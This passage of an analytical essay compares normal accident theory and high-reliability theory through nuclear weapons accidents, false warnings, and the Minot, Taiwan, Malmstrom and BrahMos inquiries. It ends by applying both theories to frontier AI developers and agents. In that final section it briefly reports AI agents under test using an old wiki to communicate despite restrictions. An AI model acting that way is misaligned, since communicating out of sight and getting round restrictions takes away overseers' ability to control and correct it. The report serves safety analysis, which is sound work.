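The best way around this is to compare organizations that use much the same technology. Bourrier did so at four nuclear power plants, later five, including Diablo Canyon, which the Berkeley group had also studied. She found that workers adjusted the rules informally often at some plants and seldom at others, and traced the difference to how each plant was organized. This supports the Berkeley view that organization matters even where the physics is similar, although she reports differences in behaviour, not accident rates. She adds that such research has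 become harder because plants now watch visiting social scientists through committees that leave less room for trust.

### Sagan's political reply

Sagan replied by shifting the argument to interests and power. Groups inside an organization have their own interests, such as budgets, promotion and freedom from blame, and these affect what people report and which lessons they act on. A commander who knows exactly how a reliable organization behaves may still have good personal reasons not to run one.

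Even if the Berkeley researchers had found practices that work, Sagan could ask why powerful people would adopt them when they cost money or expose mistakes. In the 1974 dispute over weapons safety, for example, Sandia's engineers had the relevant knowledge and passed it on, but the Pentagon delayed for years. This objection answers La Porte better than another list of near-misses would have.

However, a political explanation fits awkwardly with Perrow's theory, although Perrow welcomed it as an enhancement. In 1999 the sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in *The limits of normal accident theory* that adding interest groups and power replaced the theory rather than expanding it. He also thought the original theory covered only a very small category of accidents and defined its terms badly.

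Hopkins is right that evidence for Perrow's explanation does not support Sagan's, or vice versa. Perrow's explanation fits the bear at Duluth, while Sagan's fits the shortcuts at Malmstrom.

Cooke (2003), in *Learning from Incidents*, tried to connect the two theories through incident reporting. He proposed that encouraging people to report more incidents would drive continuous improvement, make incidents less severe, and over time turn an organization into a high-reliability one. Sagan's evidence suggests that this first step can fail, because the false radar warnings of 1962 never appeared in the official after-action reports. Cooke's proposal is plausible if someone outside the chain of command protects the reporters, as NASA did for pilots. If the reporters' own superiors run the system, it may collect only the incidents that embarrass nobody.

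Later high-reliability researchers have taken up some of Sagan's concerns. In a chapter of *Organizing for Reliability*, a handbook Roberts edited with Ranga Ramanujam, John Carroll recommends looking at an organization's politics as well as its formal design and culture. In the same book, Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai write that naming one overriding goal may not be enough when safety and efficiency conflict. They describe reliable organizations as continually bargaining over which goal comes first. This is closer to what Sagan found in the archives than to the 1991 claim that everyone in these organizations agreed on the priorities.

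The dispute also reached specialists in nuclear strategy. In 1994 *Security Studies* printed a review by Peter Feaver, *The Politics of Inadvertence*, directly before Sagan's essay *Organized for Accidents*. The books Feaver discussed included Bruce Blair's *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993). Blair had already placed the danger in the command and control systems of both superpowers, and he warned that the Soviet breakup had added new dangers, such as the theft or sale of warheads. He attributed much of the risk to policy, such as the option to launch before enemy missiles had landed. Governments decide how much of a missile's fixed flight time to allow for checking a warning, so part of the tight coupling that Perrow saw in the technology was a political choice.

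### Attempts to reconcile the theories

Scholars began trying to combine the two theories soon after the exchange. Rijpma's *Complexity, Tight–Coupling and Reliability* (1997) tried to connect them, and Bourrier reports that William Bain agreed two years later that they complemented each other. Others chose between them, including Peter Mascini, who sided with Perrow. By 2003 Rijpma had titled another article on the subject *From Deadlock to Dead End*.

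In a 2009 article in *Human Relations*, the management scholars Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia tried again to reconcile the two theories. They argued that the theories seem to conflict because they look at accidents at different points in time. At Three Mile Island, for example, the emergency pumps' valves were closed for two days, and an attentive crew could have found them at any moment, which is the sort of thing high-reliability researchers study. Once the pumps failed, four faults combined within thirteen seconds. Perrow's theory applies to this stage, because nobody could have understood the faults that fast.

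Perrow rejected the proposal. The three scholars summarize his objections in their answer, *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (2009), so the wording is that of his opponents. In their summary, he made four points:

- The misuse of bureaucratic power could explain some accidents.
- Normal accidents come from the characteristics of a system and are inevitable whether or not people follow high-reliability practices.
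- Complexity and coupling do not depend on how long a system has been operating, or on when one looks at it.
- High-reliability theory cannot explain the sub-class of accidents that his theory covers, so his theory should stay alongside the others.

The point about power is close to Sagan's political reply, and it concerns accidents that Perrow's own theory does not cover. The last point is also modest, because it applies only to a sub-class of accidents, which by Perrow's own account excludes Bhopal, Chernobyl and *Challenger*.

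Perrow's claim that time is irrelevant is the least convincing. NORAD's warning system was more complex on 9 November 1979 than on days when nobody was testing software on the live computers. Air Force fighters were more tightly coupled to a false alarm after they had moved to unfamiliar airfields with nuclear rockets on board. Perrow could answer that a system in which people can make such changes was complex all along. But then almost any system might turn out to be complex, and nobody could classify a system before it had an accident.

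The claim that normal accidents happen whatever people do can mean that good practices cannot reduce the risk to zero, which La Porte never disputed, or that they do not reduce it at all, which would contradict the Berkeley work. Perrow's usual argument about unforeseen interactions supports only the first meaning, since a well-trained crew that spots faults early leaves fewer of them to combine.

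Six years later, Le Coze revisited *Normal Accidents*. He agreed that catastrophes had kept happening, as the book would lead one to expect, but he believed that its most valuable contribution may be a second, less obvious message rather than the technological determinism that critics had attacked. He asks in his title whether Perrow was "right for the wrong reasons". The 1962 evidence makes that a good question, because a reader could accept Perrow's warning about nuclear weapons based on what officers at Malmstrom did and conclude nothing about interactive complexity.

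More recent work has not settled the debate. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, writes that the core arguments have been remarkably stable over the years. He reports complaints that the main concepts are imprecise and questions about whether the traditions start from different assumptions.

### Facts, definitions and whether to have the technology

Part of the disagreement is factual. Researchers could test whether the practices seen on carriers lower the rate of serious accidents elsewhere by comparing similar organizations that follow them to different degrees. They could also test whether people report more problems when nobody can punish them for reporting, and whether their organizations then fix more of those problems. Sagan's claim about learning is also factual, so the released records could count for or against it.

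Other parts of the dispute are about definitions, which more documents cannot settle. Whether Three Mile Island was a normal accident depends on how strictly one reads "anticipated" and on how hard the operators' company had tried to run the plant safely. Rochlin's criteria determine whether the Strategic Air Command was a high-reliability organization.

In a chapter of Roberts's handbook, Paul Schulman and Emery Roe offer a distinction that might clear up some of the confusion. An organization must rule out some events entirely, such as a release of radioactive material. It should avoid others, such as foreseeable errors. It cannot avoid still others, and the standard for those is how quickly it recovers.

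Under this scheme, an accidental nuclear detonation is an event to rule out, and a test tape on a live warning display is an error to avoid. Faulty chips are probably unavoidable, so the officers of June 1980 are judged on their response. They did well to recognize the false data within minutes, but less well in taking half an hour to end the alarm. Sagan's supporters can then treat false warnings as different kinds of failure, and his critics don't have to explain every one away.

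The remaining disagreement is about whether some technologies should exist. In the invented example, the excellent organization averaged one catastrophe in 1,000 years. A power company might be proud of that record, but many people would find the same rate of nuclear war intolerable, even if they accepted all the Berkeley findings. Perrow concluded that society should abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Studies of flight decks cannot refute that conclusion because it is a judgement about what people should risk.

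The Berkeley researchers mostly declined to make such judgements. La Porte thought an academic's job was to understand these organizations, not design them, and Bourrier says he liked to take the point of view of the "stewardee", the person such an organization is supposed to look after. From 1998 to 2003, La Porte studied nuclear missions at Los Alamos that would have to last for generations. Someone has to look after the weapons and waste that already exist, so his research remains useful even to someone who agrees with Perrow.

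Sagan drew a narrower conclusion in *Limits of safety*, his conference abstract. He expected new nuclear states to run even greater risks of weapons accidents than the United States had, which is a reason to stop nuclear weapons from spreading whether or not the existing arsenals should be abolished. His prediction is hard to check when governments keep their mishaps secret.

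## What a record without an accidental nuclear explosion can show

Sagan's prediction about new nuclear states is hard to check, but the American record without an accidental nuclear explosion is long. Simple statistics limit how much either optimists or pessimists can claim from it.

### Eighty-one quiet years

If the chance p of an accidental nuclear explosion is the same every year, the chance of 81 years in a row without one, from 1945 to 2026, is (1 − p)^81. Setting this equal to 0.05, a threshold statisticians often use, gives a p of about 3.6 per cent, which is the 95 per cent upper limit. Any higher rate would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of producing this record.

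The limit is not an estimate of the real rate, which could be far lower. Very different rates fit the record fairly well:

| True chance of an explosion per year | Chance of none in 81 years |
|---|---|
| 3.6% | 5% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 0.01% | 99% |

The second and third rows match the ordinary and excellent organizations in the earlier example, which have one catastrophe in 100 years and one in 1,000 respectively. The clean record is about twice as likely if the organization is excellent, so someone who thought the two equally likely in 1945 should now favour the excellent one by about two to one. This gives the optimists some support, but not much. The odds would reach twenty to one only after about 330 years without a catastrophe.

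The calculation also assumes that the yearly chance never changed, which is false. The country had a handful of bombs in 1945, kept armed bombers in the air for much of the 1960s, and took its bombers off alert in 1991. A year without an accidental nuclear explosion in the 2010s is therefore poor evidence about the risk in 1961. Sealed-pit weapons arrived in the late 1950s and airborne alert ended in 1968, so the two overlapped for about ten years. For those years alone, the upper limit on the yearly chance is about 26 per cent.

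Whether an accident is bound to happen eventually also depends on how the yearly chance changes. The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought that "the laws of probability virtually guarantee such an accident", in a passage reprinted in the Center for Defense Information's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981). He was right if the yearly chance stays above some fixed level. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of an explosion is about 63 per cent over a century and 99 per cent over five centuries. But if the chance starts at 1 per cent and halves every ten years, the chance of an explosion ever happening is only about 14 per cent, however long the weapons exist. Perrow's claim that accidents are "inevitable" depends on the same assumption. Morgenstern expected the risk to grow because the number of weapons was growing, but the American arsenal later shrank.

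### Thirty-two accidents

Years are a crude measure because a bomb in a bunker is seldom in danger. It makes more sense to count the times a weapon fell, burned or crashed, as listed in the Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons 1950-1980*. The William J. Perry Project's web page *Nuclear Accidents* gives the official count as 32 in one answer and 33 in the next, but the Department's document contains 32 summaries. None of the 32 accidents caused a nuclear explosion, so the same method gives an upper limit of about 9 per cent on the chance of one in each accident.

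By the Pentagon's descriptions, 16 of these 32 accidents involved no complete weapon, so they did not test the safeguards against a nuclear explosion. Usually the crew had left the capsule of nuclear material behind or stored it separately. A B-47 that disappeared over the Mediterranean in 1956 carried two capsules and no bombs, and an explosion in a Texas storage building in 1963 involved parts of weapons that workers were taking apart. The remaining 16 include one accident at sea in spring 1968 whose details the Pentagon kept secret. With 16 trials instead of 32, the limit rises to about 17 per cent.

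The limit depends heavily on what one counts:

| What one counts as a trial | Number | Upper limit per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents with a complete weapon | 16 | 17% |
| All accidents on the Pentagon's list | 32 | 9% |
| The list plus the four Thor accidents of 1962 | 36 | 8% |
| Weapons involved in any incident, 1950–1968 | at least 1,200 | 0.25% |

The last row is less reassuring than it looks, because most of the 1,200 weapons were in minor mishaps that could hardly have set them off. The trials were also not independent. For example, the four bombs aboard the B-52 that crashed at Thule went through the same fire, so they were closer to one trial than four.

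Deciding what counted as an accident also took judgment. In 1966 a nuclear warhead separated from a Navy missile in Florida, fell about eight feet and was dented. The Pentagon included the event in its 1968 list of accidents, but later reclassified it as a "significant incident" and removed it from the list. The Center for Defense Information cites a *Newsweek* report that President Kennedy learned on taking office of more than 60 accidents since the Second World War. The Pentagon's list has 21 through Goldsboro, four days after his inauguration. *Newsweek*'s source may have used a looser definition.

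The dates on the list are further evidence that the rate changed. Thirty-one of the accidents happened between 1950 and the spring of 1968, and only one in the next twelve years. The yearly trials were not independent either. The Pentagon named accidents first among its reasons for ending airborne alert, so the risk in one year depended on what had gone wrong in earlier years.

### From near-misses to a probability

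Near-misses provide information that a count of zero explosions cannot. The chance of a disaster in a given year is roughly the number of near-misses per year multiplied by the chance that each would have ended in disaster.

In ordinary industry, safety engineers can measure how often incidents turn out to be serious. Marcus and Nichols, in *On the Edge* (1999), cite Heinrich's estimate from a manufacturing plant of 300 incidents without injury and 29 with minor injuries for every one with serious consequences. A similar plant could therefore expect about one in 330 incidents to be serious. Nobody can work out such a ratio for accidental nuclear explosions, because none has happened.

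People have to judge the chance that each accident would cause a nuclear explosion, and one judgment can matter more than all the others combined. Suppose that chance was one in a thousand in 15 of the 16 accidents with complete weapons. In the other accident, at Goldsboro, only the arming switch prevented an explosion. If that switch had a one-in-a-hundred chance of failing, the chance of at least one explosion in the 16 accidents was about 2.5 per cent. If it had a one-in-ten chance, the total was about 11 per cent. The other 15 accidents add no more than 1.5 points to either figure.

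False warnings are even harder to judge, because a person had to decide at each further step. The four threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980 came to between two and three a year. If one such conference in 10,000 ended in war, the yearly risk would be about 0.03 per cent, and if one in 100 did, it would be nearly 3 per cent. Choosing between these figures requires guessing what a president would have done in a conference that was never called.

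The people closest to the events were not necessarily better at guessing the risk. Stigler (2016) recalls in *The Danger of False Peril* that Kennedy put the chance of war with the Soviet Union during the Cuban missile crisis at "between one in three and even". Stigler warns against exaggerating threats and questions how serious the danger was that led Kennedy to take such a risk. The peaceful outcome does not refute Kennedy's estimate, because even by his odds peace was at least as likely as war.

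The political scientist Andrew Bennett argues that a fuller list of close calls could help set a lower bound on nuclear risk. Secrecy leaves known lists incomplete, so the real number is presumably higher. But a longer list only raises the count of close calls, and the chance that any one of them would end in a nuclear explosion remains as uncertain as before. The list also includes doubtful cases, such as the disputed launch order on Okinawa, so the count is not strictly a minimum.

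### Warning or reassurance

In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz wrote that an organization that has had few disasters, or none, can study "near-histories", events that almost happened, and treat them as extra experience. Their example was a near-collision between two aircraft, which is evidence both that collisions are a real danger and that pilots avoid them. They saw no obvious way to decide which lesson the airline should draw.

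A bomber crash without a nuclear explosion can be a reason to raise the estimated risk of one. Suppose an officer thinks that bombers carrying nuclear weapons break up in the air either once in 10 years or once in 100, and that such a crash causes a nuclear explosion either one time in 10 or one time in 100. He considers the two possibilities in each case equally likely. In the first year a bomber breaks up without a nuclear explosion. His estimate of how often bombers break up should rise from 5.5 to about 9.2 per cent a year, while his estimate of the chance that a crash causes a nuclear explosion should fall only from 5.5 to about 5.3 per cent. The yearly risk of a nuclear explosion is the product of the two, so his estimate of it should rise by about 60 per cent.

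The near-miss is mainly a warning to him, because he has learned that something he thought might be rare is probably common. If he had already known how often bombers break up, the safe outcome would have slightly reassured him. NORAD's officers were closer to this second position when they evaluated thousands of routine detections each year, but they learned of a fault they had not known about from the first false attack warning caused by a computer test.

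In one experiment in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley had students, NASA staff and contractors read about a fictional manager who had cut corners before launching an unmanned spacecraft. The manager made the same decisions in all three versions, but the mission succeeded in one, was saved from a fault by a lucky alignment with the sun in another, and was destroyed by the same fault in the third. Participants judged the lucky manager about as favourably as the successful one, and both much more favourably than the one whose spacecraft was lost.

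In another experiment, participants decided whether an imaginary Mars rover should drive on or wait out a likely dust storm. All of them knew the odds of damage, but those who also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive. Since they already knew the odds, the earlier luck should not have affected their decision. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that the near-misses had made the same risk feel less dangerous.

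The decisions in these experiments were imaginary and had no consequences for the participants, so we cannot infer from them how a duty officer would behave. The results do resemble Strategic Air Command's decision to keep flying armed bombers for seven years after Goldsboro, although SAC also had strategic reasons for the flights. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Hazard Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) later found that people took more risk when they saw a near-miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as one that almost happened. An after-action report that stresses how well the crew coped could therefore encourage the next crew to take more risk, even if the report is accurate.

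Evidence from civilian nuclear plants is more encouraging. Marcus and Nichols measured drift towards danger by the regulator's count of "significant events", such as damage to important safety equipment. The worst tenth of plants averaged 2.7 a year and the best 0.23. In a study of 74 plants from 1980 to 1985, low profits tended to come before more such events, though Marcus and Nichols caution that the study had many variables for so few plants. After the regulator put plants on its watch list, they raised their average spending on operations and maintenance by 77 per cent, against 36 per cent at other plants. Higher spending does not prove that a plant became safer, and the plants under pressure often changed only after a painful public incident. Even so, the regulator kept the count and could act on it, so managers could not treat every event that ended without an accident as a success.

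### Control or luck

Historians of the nuclear age disagree about the second number too, though they seldom express it as a probability. Tertrais (2017), in *"On The Brink"—Really?*, reviewed the best-known close calls and argued that none came very close to nuclear war. He credits the record to prudent leaders and effective controls. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, is also sceptical of nuclear alarm. He notes that no one has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, despite many crises and wars involving nuclear powers, and that the last real threat of thermonuclear war was arguably the Cuban missile crisis.

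The zero-event limit gives Tertrais a good argument. If there have been 30 close calls and each had a 10 per cent chance of ending in disaster, the chance of escaping all 30 was about 4 per cent. The more close calls people describe as extremely dangerous, the harder it is to explain why none ended in disaster. But if each had a 3 per cent chance, the chance of escaping all 30 was about 40 per cent, and few people would call a 3 per cent chance of nuclear war acceptable.

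Others think luck deserves more credit. *The unbearable lightness of luck* (Pelopidas, 2017) argues that overconfidence in the control of nuclear weapons is itself dangerous, and that scholars too readily assume that fear of the weapons automatically produces caution. It calls for research that takes luck seriously. Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), which Pelopidas co-wrote, concludes that the world "has, indeed, been lucky" and that individuals, often disobeying protocol, prevented disaster on several occasions.

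Even a safeguard that works nine times in ten needs some luck, so it is more precise to ask whether the thing that stopped an event was there for that purpose. In June 1980 it was, because the independent sensors worked as designed. On the submarine B-59 it was not, if Ketov's account is right, because Arkhipov happened to be aboard. Goldsboro falls in between, because the arming switch was there for that purpose but was unreliable. Luck therefore seems to have mattered more in 1962 than in 1980, which fits the improvised arrangements of the Cuban missile crisis.

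Chatham House's point about disobedience should be weighed against the case of the officers at Malmstrom, who also got around the rules but made their missiles less safe. Anyone counting the people whose rule-breaking prevented a disaster should also count those whose rule-breaking made one more likely, and the second group had more reason to keep quiet.

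## Outside inquiries into nuclear forces since 2007

Sagan picked his cases from the archives, knowing how each had ended. Events since he published his claims in 1993 are a fairer test. American nuclear forces have had several embarrassing failures since 2007, and panels from outside the units involved investigated them.

### Six warheads at Minot

In August 2007 the Air Force was retiring some of its nuclear cruise missiles. Crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota removed the warheads, and B-52s carried the missiles to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana on pylons, underwing racks that hold six missiles each. On 29 August the crews collected a pylon whose missiles still had their warheads. The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, traced the mistake to a change of plan in its *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008). Maintenance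 staff had decided to send a different pylon, whose missiles had parts close to their expiry dates. They changed the movement plan but not the daily worksheets, which the crews followed.

Four groups should have checked the missiles: the crew that opened the storage building, the crew that towed the pylons, the crew chief who accepted them at the aircraft, and the aircrew. Newton (2007) told reporters in *U.S. DOD Briefing on B-52 Munitions and the 'Bent Spear' Incident* that the B-52's radar navigator had made only a spot check of the pylon without nuclear warheads. The bomber flew to Barksdale the next morning. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*, the warheads then sat on the ramp for nine hours until a Barksdale crew followed the procedure and found them. They had been missing for more than 36 hours without anyone noticing.

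These checks were meant to be four safeguards in series, but every group believed it was handling dummies, so all four had the same reason not to look, a common-mode failure. The Barksdale crew presumably expected dummies too but looked anyway, which is the discipline that high-reliability theory describes.

### Whether the mistake was isolated

In early September 2007 an Air Force spokesman called the event an "isolated mistake" that airmen had discovered during internal checks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Airmen at Barksdale had discovered it during a check, but the checks at Minot had failed. In October, after a six-week internal investigation, Newton also called it isolated. He blamed a limited number of airmen for ignoring procedures that had "proven to be sound", though he admitted that standards had slipped at both bases. He said the weapons were "never unsecured".

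Senators questioned this account at a February 2008 hearing, published as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008). Senator Carl Levin asked Lieutenant General Daniel Darnell whether the pilots had known what they were carrying. They had not. Levin then asked whether the extra guards the Air Force posts around an aircraft with nuclear weapons had been present at Minot, and Darnell said no.

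The Defense Science Board panel found that the procedures had decayed. The Air Force had stopped having crews sign for bomber weapons by serial number at each handover, though it kept the practice for missile warheads. Workers had once marked dummy missiles with placards on several sides of the pylon and orange cones around it. By 2007 Minot used a sheet of paper, and the panel could find no written rule for the marking. The first check should have taken about 45 minutes, with no other work going on, but tow crews began hooking up their trailers during it. Some airmen did not think an instruction to "verify" the payload required them to look at it.

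The panel also interviewed other crews and found the same confusion among them. This comparison, which Perrow said accident investigators rarely make, provides the best evidence that the mistake was not isolated. Hans Kristensen, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Safety and the Saga About the Missing Bent Spear*, suggests another reason the event could look unique. The Air Force apparently never assigned it to a formal category of nuclear incident, so anyone searching official categories for a pattern would have missed it.

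The military ran three inquiries into Minot, and those with a broader scope found broader causes. The first, into the event itself, blamed leadership and discipline at two bases. An Air Force-wide "blue ribbon" review judged the policies sound but found that nuclear expertise was declining. The Defense Science Board examined the whole department and found that attention had fallen almost everywhere except in the Navy's operating forces and the land-based missile force. In 1990 a four-star general had run the bombers and missiles as his main job, but by 2007 most of the senior officers who worked on nuclear matters every day were colonels. Bomber crews spent perhaps 5 to 20 per cent of their time on the nuclear mission. One B-52 commander told the panel, "The nuclear mission is all about procedures; the conventional mission is about operational results."

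On one point, an inquiry's scope mattered more than its independence. The Air Force's own blue ribbon review found that units knew about inspections up to 18 months ahead and chose their best people for them. The first investigation had examined inspections back to 1996 and found no evidence of this.

### Missile parts sent to Taiwan

In October and November 2006, Taiwan received four forward sections from Minuteman missiles instead of the helicopter batteries it had ordered from the United States. Forward sections are the nose-cone assemblies that contain a warhead's fuze, and these held no nuclear material. The delivery dates come from the Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons Management's *The Air Force's Nuclear Mission* (2008), while Miles (2008), in *Top Air Force Leaders Resign Following Nuclear Component Mishandling*, puts the shipment in August. Nobody knew about the mistake for more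 than a year, and officials did not properly recover the parts until March 2008.

The task force, chaired by former defense secretary James Schlesinger, traced the error partly to a cost-saving measure. In a round of base closures that began in 1995, the government shut the Air Force's only central depot for maintaining nuclear weapons equipment. About 12,000 items, including the forward sections, moved into the system for ordinary supplies without a proper risk assessment.

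Defense Secretary Robert Gates asked Admiral Kirkland Donald, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, to investigate. Donald's report is classified, so the public knows it mainly from Gates's summary. 6abc's *Air Force leaders ousted in historic shake-up* quotes the summary's main points, that the Air Force lacked "a critical self-assessment culture" and that many of the problems behind the two incidents "have been known or should have been known". On 5 June 2008 Gates announced the resignations of the Air Force's civilian secretary, Michael Wynne, and its chief of staff, General Michael Moseley.

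After the Cold War false alarms, officials blamed a tape and a chip. This time two top officials lost their jobs, which counts against Sagan's expectation that powerful people avoid responsibility. But Gates had also clashed with Air Force leaders over fighter production and surveillance aircraft, which may have contributed to his decision. He said he had acted "entirely on Admiral Donald's report", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Washington Watch*, but the report is secret, so outsiders cannot check his claim.

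Schlesinger's second report covered the whole Defense Department. Government Executive's *Panel finds erosion of nuclear deterrence mission widespread at Defense* (2009) quotes him describing a "distressing degree of inattention" among senior officials. This time Gates disciplined no one, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Schlesinger's Second Bite* pointed out. The point is fair, though the magazine's publisher, an Air Force association, has an interest in making it.

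The outside panels had interests of their own. Larry Welch, who chaired the Defense Science Board panel, had commanded the Strategic Air Command (SAC) and then the Air Force, and most of the other members were retired officers or weapons scientists. Gates had asked Schlesinger's group to improve the handling of weapons and to strengthen international confidence in the American deterrent. In the Federation of American Scientists' *The Minot Investigations*, Kristensen argues that the second task turned the investigation into advocacy for nuclear weapons.

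The panels also disagreed about the remedy. Welch's group rejected putting all the Air Force's nuclear forces under one subordinate headquarters because a large reorganization could delay the fixes. Seven months later Schlesinger's group recommended putting bombers and missiles under one major command, and the Air Force did so.

### Perfect scores at Malmstrom

In January 2014 the Air Force announced that missile launch officers at Malmstrom, the Montana base where crews had hurried missiles onto alert in 1962, had been sharing answers to their regular exams on procedures. Investigators had come across the cheating while looking into illegal drugs. The Air Force soon suspended 92 of the base's roughly 190 launch officers, some of whom had known about the cheating and had not reported it.

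The pass mark was 90 per cent, but the Air Force secretary, Deborah Lee James, told reporters that the officers had cheated because they felt driven to score 100. She described a climate of stress and fear. Commanders had used the scores to decide promotions, so an honest officer who scored 95 could lose a promotion to a colleague who cheated. Anyone who reported the cheating would have exposed friends and superiors. Headquarters could learn almost nothing about the crews from these scores.

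Outsiders had missed the problem too. Welch's task force re-examined the Air Force's nuclear units for the Defense Science Board's *Air Force Nuclear Enterprise Follow-on Review* and finished gathering information in December 2012. PBS reported that the force was rated "thoroughly professional" in 2013. The reviewers had the same difficulty as the Berkeley researchers on aircraft carriers, because people seldom tell visitors what they are hiding from their own commanders.

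The cheating was one of several scandals. *Independent Review of DOD's Nuclear Enterprise* (MacDonald, 2014) also lists a general who lost his command after getting drunk on a trip to Russia and the deputy chief of U.S. Strategic Command, who lost his post over counterfeit gambling chips. Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel ordered two reviews, one internal and one independent. Madelyn Creedon, a Pentagon official who had been counsel to the Senate committee at the 2008 hearing, helped lead the internal review. Welch and a retired admiral, John Harvey, led the independent one. They visited every Navy and Air Force nuclear unit in the United States and three sites in Europe, according to the Department of Defense (2014).

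Welch and Harvey found that little had changed since 2008. A magazine article reposted by vLex reports that they praised the junior ranks, who had endured "draconian responses" to the earlier scandals, and blamed leaders for not fixing the system or supplying proper equipment. Officials disclosed that the three missile bases had only one set of tools for attaching warheads, which they shared by courier. The reviews also described a culture of constant inspection and micromanagement, in which units aimed for a clean record and people feared the consequences of small errors.

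Part of that culture was a response to Minot. In 2008 the Defense Science Board panel asked for more comprehensive inspections, and Schlesinger's group wanted more frequent ones. Kristensen's *Defense Science Board* reported that three and a half years after Minot, the board was advising the Air Force to hold fewer inspections. Sagan had argued that safeguards can create new dangers, and in this case too many inspections probably encouraged people to conceal mistakes.

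### The missile that India fired into Pakistan

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile, which landed near Mian Channu, Pakistan. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. India is generally thought to arm the BrahMos with conventional explosives, but both countries have nuclear weapons, and a radar operator cannot tell what a missile carries.

Pakistan's military announced the intrusion the next day. A day later India's defence ministry admitted the launch and blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance. In August the Indian Air Force said a court of inquiry had found that three officers departed from standard procedures, and that the government had dismissed them.

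India's government had therefore changed its explanation from a machine fault to the actions of three people, and nobody outside the government could test either version. Pakistan demanded a joint investigation and did not get one. One of the dismissed officers argued in the Delhi High Court that he had training only in maintenance, not in operations. The government defended its decision not to hold a trial partly by saying that the evidence was sensitive. That may be true, but the public has no way of finding out whether the officers' training was at fault.

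The accident is consistent with Sagan's prediction that new nuclear states would run greater risks than the United States had, but one case cannot establish a rate. India could hardly have kept the accident secret, because the missile landed in another country.

### What the remedies changed

| Event | People | Procedures | Organization or equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts sent to Taiwan, 2006 | The Air Force's two top leaders resigned | Strict tracking of nuclear-related parts | The Air Force took storage back from a general supply agency |
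| Minot, 2007 | Seven leaders removed; 13 people punished under military law | Tighter rules for handovers and scheduling | One command for bombers and missiles |
| Malmstrom, 2014 | Nine commanders removed | Exams marked only pass or fail | New posts, better storage buildings and several billion dollars |
| BrahMos launch, 2022 | Three officers dismissed | A review of operating, maintenance and inspection rules | None announced |

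In every case people were punished, usually before much else had changed. The most useful remedy for a mistake like Minot's was probably the Defense Science Board panel's recommendation to store live and dummy missiles in separate buildings, so that crews who skip a check can't confuse them so easily. Pass-or-fail marking was also a good remedy, because it removed most of the reward for cheating.

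Welch told the Senate that his group had been finding deficiencies since 1992, and that officials had corrected them each time but the corrections "didn't endure". After 2014 Congress therefore had its auditors at GAO follow up the reviews, from which the Pentagon had drawn 175 recommendations and split them into 247 tasks for its branches. In *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), GAO reported progress but thought the Pentagon could monitor results and risks better. According to GAO, the Pentagon closed only nine more tasks between March 2020 and August 2021, by which time it had proposed closing another 11. Slow closure may be a good sign if officials are waiting for results, and the Pentagon had told the services in 2016 to use performance measures. But even a closed task is weak evidence that junior officers have become less afraid to admit mistakes.

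### Outside panels and hindsight

The Air Force's internal investigation quickly established which checks had failed at Minot, and later inquiries largely accepted its reconstruction. The outside panel could add the failings of headquarters, which a commander investigating two bases had little reason to examine. It could also compare the event with earlier warnings, which were not shaped by hindsight. In 1995, 12 years before Minot, an advisory committee had written that if the major commands paid less attention to the nuclear mission, bomber crews would inevitably come to care less about it.

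But Welch's panel selected this warning after the accident from what it called a much larger set of reports. The 1995 committee had also praised the bomber units' pride and competence, and a 1998 panel still rated the expertise of operational units highly. An official reading these reports at the time would have had less reason for alarm than a reader in 2008. Welch's panel also conceded good reasons for most of the changes it blamed, such as disbanding SAC.

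Hindsight can also lead investigators to look for the next failure where the last one happened. In 2008 the panel described the land-based missile force as "tightly focused" on its mission and directed most of its advice at bombers and headquarters. Six years later the cheating scandal emerged in the missile force.

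## Whether either theory fits AI developers

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They also build AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks such as writing software or operating websites without a person approving each step. Like the nuclear commands, these developers mostly judge for themselves how dangerous their systems are and how well their safeguards work.

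It is better to place AI developers on Perrow's chart according to how they work, and only then ask what has gone wrong, to avoid the circularity he admitted in the chart.

### A developer on Perrow's chart

Interactive complexity is the easier variable to judge. Perrow's signs of it include processes that nobody fully understands and operators who must infer what is happening from indirect readings. Both apply to a large AI model. Engineers cannot tell how it will behave by reading the billions of numbers set in training, so they test it and infer the rest. Another sign is a component that serves several others. A developer may run thousands of agents on one model, so any weakness in the model is present in all of them and could cause a common-mode failure.

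Hochstein (2026) argues in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* that AI agents are the most complex software people have ever built. He was responding to a proposal that companies let agents handle faults in their computer systems first and call a person only when the agents get stuck. He compares this to automating a control system. Engineers might sleep better, but they would be adding a very complex component just when the rest of the system was misbehaving.

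Agents can also affect one another. Ten agents that can exchange messages form 45 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500, not counting larger groups. Most pairs will never cause trouble, but nobody can test them all in advance. Forbidding contact may not be enough. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that in 2026 some OpenAI agents under test used an old wiki site to communicate despite restrictions. Like the leaking shaft seal on the *Dauntless Colocotronis*, the wiki created a connection that no designer had intended.

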